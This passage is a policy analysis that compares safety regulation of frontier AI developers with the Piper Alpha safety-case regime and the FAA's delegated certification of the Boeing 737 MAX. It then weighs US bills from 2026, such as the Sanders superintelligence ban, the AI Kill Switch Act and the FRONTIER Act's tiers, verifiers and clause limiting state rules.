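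The third step would be hard to copy. HSE could hire engineers with long experience of gas, steel and fire. Few people outside the leading developers have comparable experience with frontier models, and a developer can pay those people far more than a ministry can. A regulator that can't follow a safety case may accept or reject it for the wrong reasons, such as politeness or fear.

### Delegated checks on the 737 MAX

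In American aviation, the government sets strict public rules and lets companies do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated part of its certification work because it doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. Under a programme that began at Boeing in 2009, the company's own employees reviewed its designs on the FAA's behalf.

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on the reading of a single sensor. False readings triggered it on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

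The FAA has a strict standard for failures that could prevent an aircraft from landing safely. The chance of such a failure must be extremely small, which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion for each hour of flight, and no single fault may cause it. A criterion this specific would be very useful to an auditor.

But the rule applies fully only to failures that someone has classified as catastrophic. Boeing put an MCAS failure in less serious categories, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. During development, Boeing also gave the software much more power to move the tail, and key FAA staff didn't learn of the change or its significance.

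The transportation committee of the House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that, in a simulator test years before the crashes, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and had called the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents in this role had perceived undue pressure.

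An international panel of aviation authorities had reached a similar conclusion in October 2019, finding that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and introduced penalties for interfering with them.

Delegation alone did not cause the crashes, and aircraft certified under similar arrangements have an excellent record. But delegation meant that the company paid the people who decided which rule applied. Anthropic is in a comparable position when it decides whether a model is "highly capable" and therefore needs an automatic outside review. Even strict government rules for highly capable models would not protect anyone from a dangerous model that its developer had put in a lower class.

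### The case for binding public rules

Senator Bernie Sanders objects to letting a handful of technology executives "write their own rules" when the future of humanity is at stake, according to a copy of his press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026.

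Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, a company would also need a federal charter and would have to give regulators access to its systems, staff and premises.

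One argument for such rules is based on consent. People who never chose to use a model could die because of it, and while they have no say in a company's risk tiers, they would have at least some say, through their government, in how much danger the company may impose on them.

A better argument for this bill comes from Anthropic, though the company didn't use it that way. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because careless rivals would continue and determine how fast the field moved. If that is right, no developer can sustain a strict rule alone, however sincerely its staff want one. A law that bound all developers would remove the problem, at least inside the country that passed it. A developer could then admit that its model had crossed a threshold without losing the market to its nearest competitor.

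At present, a developer loses nothing while governments argue about the rules. Under the pause in the Sanders bill, it could not continue its most advanced work until the rules existed, so it would have a strong reason to help finish them, but also to lobby for weak ones.

The bill's criteria are also vague, though. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, without specifying which domains count or whose performance is the standard. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a model qualifies, much as they could about Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration", but a mistake under the bill might send someone to prison. The rules for approving lesser models don't exist yet, and the bill mostly specifies who would write them.

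Other bills would impose narrower duties. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the summer, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. This duty is unusually easy to audit, since the auditor can ask the developer to shut down a model and watch. That test would not cover copies that someone has stolen or downloaded.

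A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers above a certain level of computing power to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would replace the voluntary testing in the June order with a legal duty, but it would not by itself make the test or its threshold public.

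### The case for letting developers write them

The opposite view is that nobody yet knows enough to set the content of safety criteria by law. Its defenders can argue, without claiming that developers are trustworthy, that a bad government rule binds every company at once and takes longer to correct than a single company's bad rule, which may be gone within weeks. If developers try different methods, outsiders can also see which works best.

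The laws' definitions give this argument some support. Legislators wanted to regulate dangerous models but couldn't measure danger, so they used computing power, which is easy to count. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If new methods made training ten times as efficient, a model that once needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 2 × 10²⁵. It would be just as dangerous, but the American laws that use the 10²⁶ threshold would no longer cover it.

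The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the chamber's main bipartisan bill, lets the official in charge raise the computing threshold but not lower it. A sensible law would let the official lower it. The provision is presumably meant to spare small companies as computing gets cheaper. But it writes into law a guess that the threshold won't need to fall as technology advances, and only Congress could correct that guess.

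The Piper Alpha inquiry also gives this side some support, because Cullen thought detailed equipment rules had distracted operators from asking what could go wrong. But he concluded that operators should write the safety argument and a regulator should judge it. Immature knowledge is a good reason to leave some numbers open, but it doesn't justify letting the company that profits from a release make the final decision on whether its own number is good enough.

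OpenAI doesn't defend full self-regulation either. In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluation "gates" that a model would have to pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). But these gates need a passing standard, and if each company set its own, the law would only require Birch to meet the criteria it had chosen for itself.

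### A public minimum

A government could also take a middle position by setting a minimum and letting each developer add its own criteria. If the minimum were to stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests, Alder could keep its promise to stop 99.9 per cent, while Birch would have to raise its figure. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to this approach among the federal bills. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

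The bill divides developers into tiers, which are described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Developers in each higher tier also have the duties of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
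| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The bill would give a new official in the Department of Commerce 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks. It lists topics much like those in the state laws and leaves developers to identify their own thresholds. The official would therefore decide whether the minimum requirements contained any numbers, and could require developers only to cover the listed topics or also to give a measure and a test method for every threshold.

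The yearly audit would cover compliance with the developer's published framework, a clearer scope than the Illinois law gives. The penalties would also be heavier, at up to $1 million per violation per day. Alder's ten days with a faulty filter could cost it $10 million, compared with $1 million in Illinois.

For the largest developers, the bill adds the adequacy review that the state laws lack. The licensed verifier must assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". If Birch were large enough, its verifier would have to judge whether 95 per cent was adequate. Each verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Commerce official decides whether to license it. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had pointed out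 the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had failed to act.

That last rule gives verifiers a reason to be strict, which a fee from the developer does not. But it might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to avoid losing their licences. A developer that receives 400 recommendations may overlook an important one.

The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. That is at least a yardstick, but it allows a great deal. Take a model that should bring $20 billion of benefits in a year and carries a 1 in 100 chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If a verifier values each life at $13 million, roughly what the US Department of Transportation uses, the expected loss of life is

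1/100 × 100,000 × $13 million = $13 billion.

The benefits are larger, so the model passes, even though the risk is 50 times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for a major accident at a single industrial site. If the benefits doubled, the FRONTIER test would allow an even higher risk, whether or not the people in danger received any of the benefits. The bill doesn't require verifiers to put a price on lives, so another verifier could weigh the same facts differently and fail the model.

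Under the bill, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use for up to 90 days, and could renew the suspension only on a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Officials would therefore have to show that continuing is dangerous, which is much harder if the most important evidence is inside the company. On an oil platform, by contrast, the operator has to show that it is safe to start.

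A top OpenAI executive has endorsed the bill's plan for third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes such audits, called it the strongest federal proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The institute also wanted clearer audit provisions and asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

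### The quarrel over a floor or a ceiling

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would limit states' power to add to federal requirements, which a federal minimum need not do. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aim the clause at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Rep. Obernolte's office describes this as a uniform national standard that prevents a patchwork of state rules.

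A uniform federal standard would let a developer write one framework and hire one auditor, and readers could compare companies under the same headings. But a weak standard would bind the whole country, and no state could show that a stricter one was workable. The federal bill took its framework and audit duties largely from the states, so Congress would be ending the kind of state experimentation that produced them.

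Trahan has since changed her mind about this clause. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would preserve state laws that are more protective. The full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that the new version would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

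A federal floor requires someone to decide which law is "more protective", a difficulty that Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises. Suppose a state required a filter that stops 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests, with an audit every three years, and the federal rule required 99 per cent with a yearly audit. A judge would have to decide which was more protective. The new text could avoid much of this difficulty by comparing laws one duty at a time.

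Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, said on 1 December that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that he suggested drawing on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. His group has an interest in a single lenient standard, but the White House accord did leave both questions open.

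Any of these bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, so Congress would have to act quickly to enact one in its present form. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Trahan or Sanders could reintroduce a bill. But Trump has resisted this kind of federal oversight and could veto such a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. With full attendance, that is 31 more votes than the Democrats' current count in the House and 11 more in the Senate. All three speakers on Schruers's panel, including a Republican legislator from Utah and a privacy advocate, doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.
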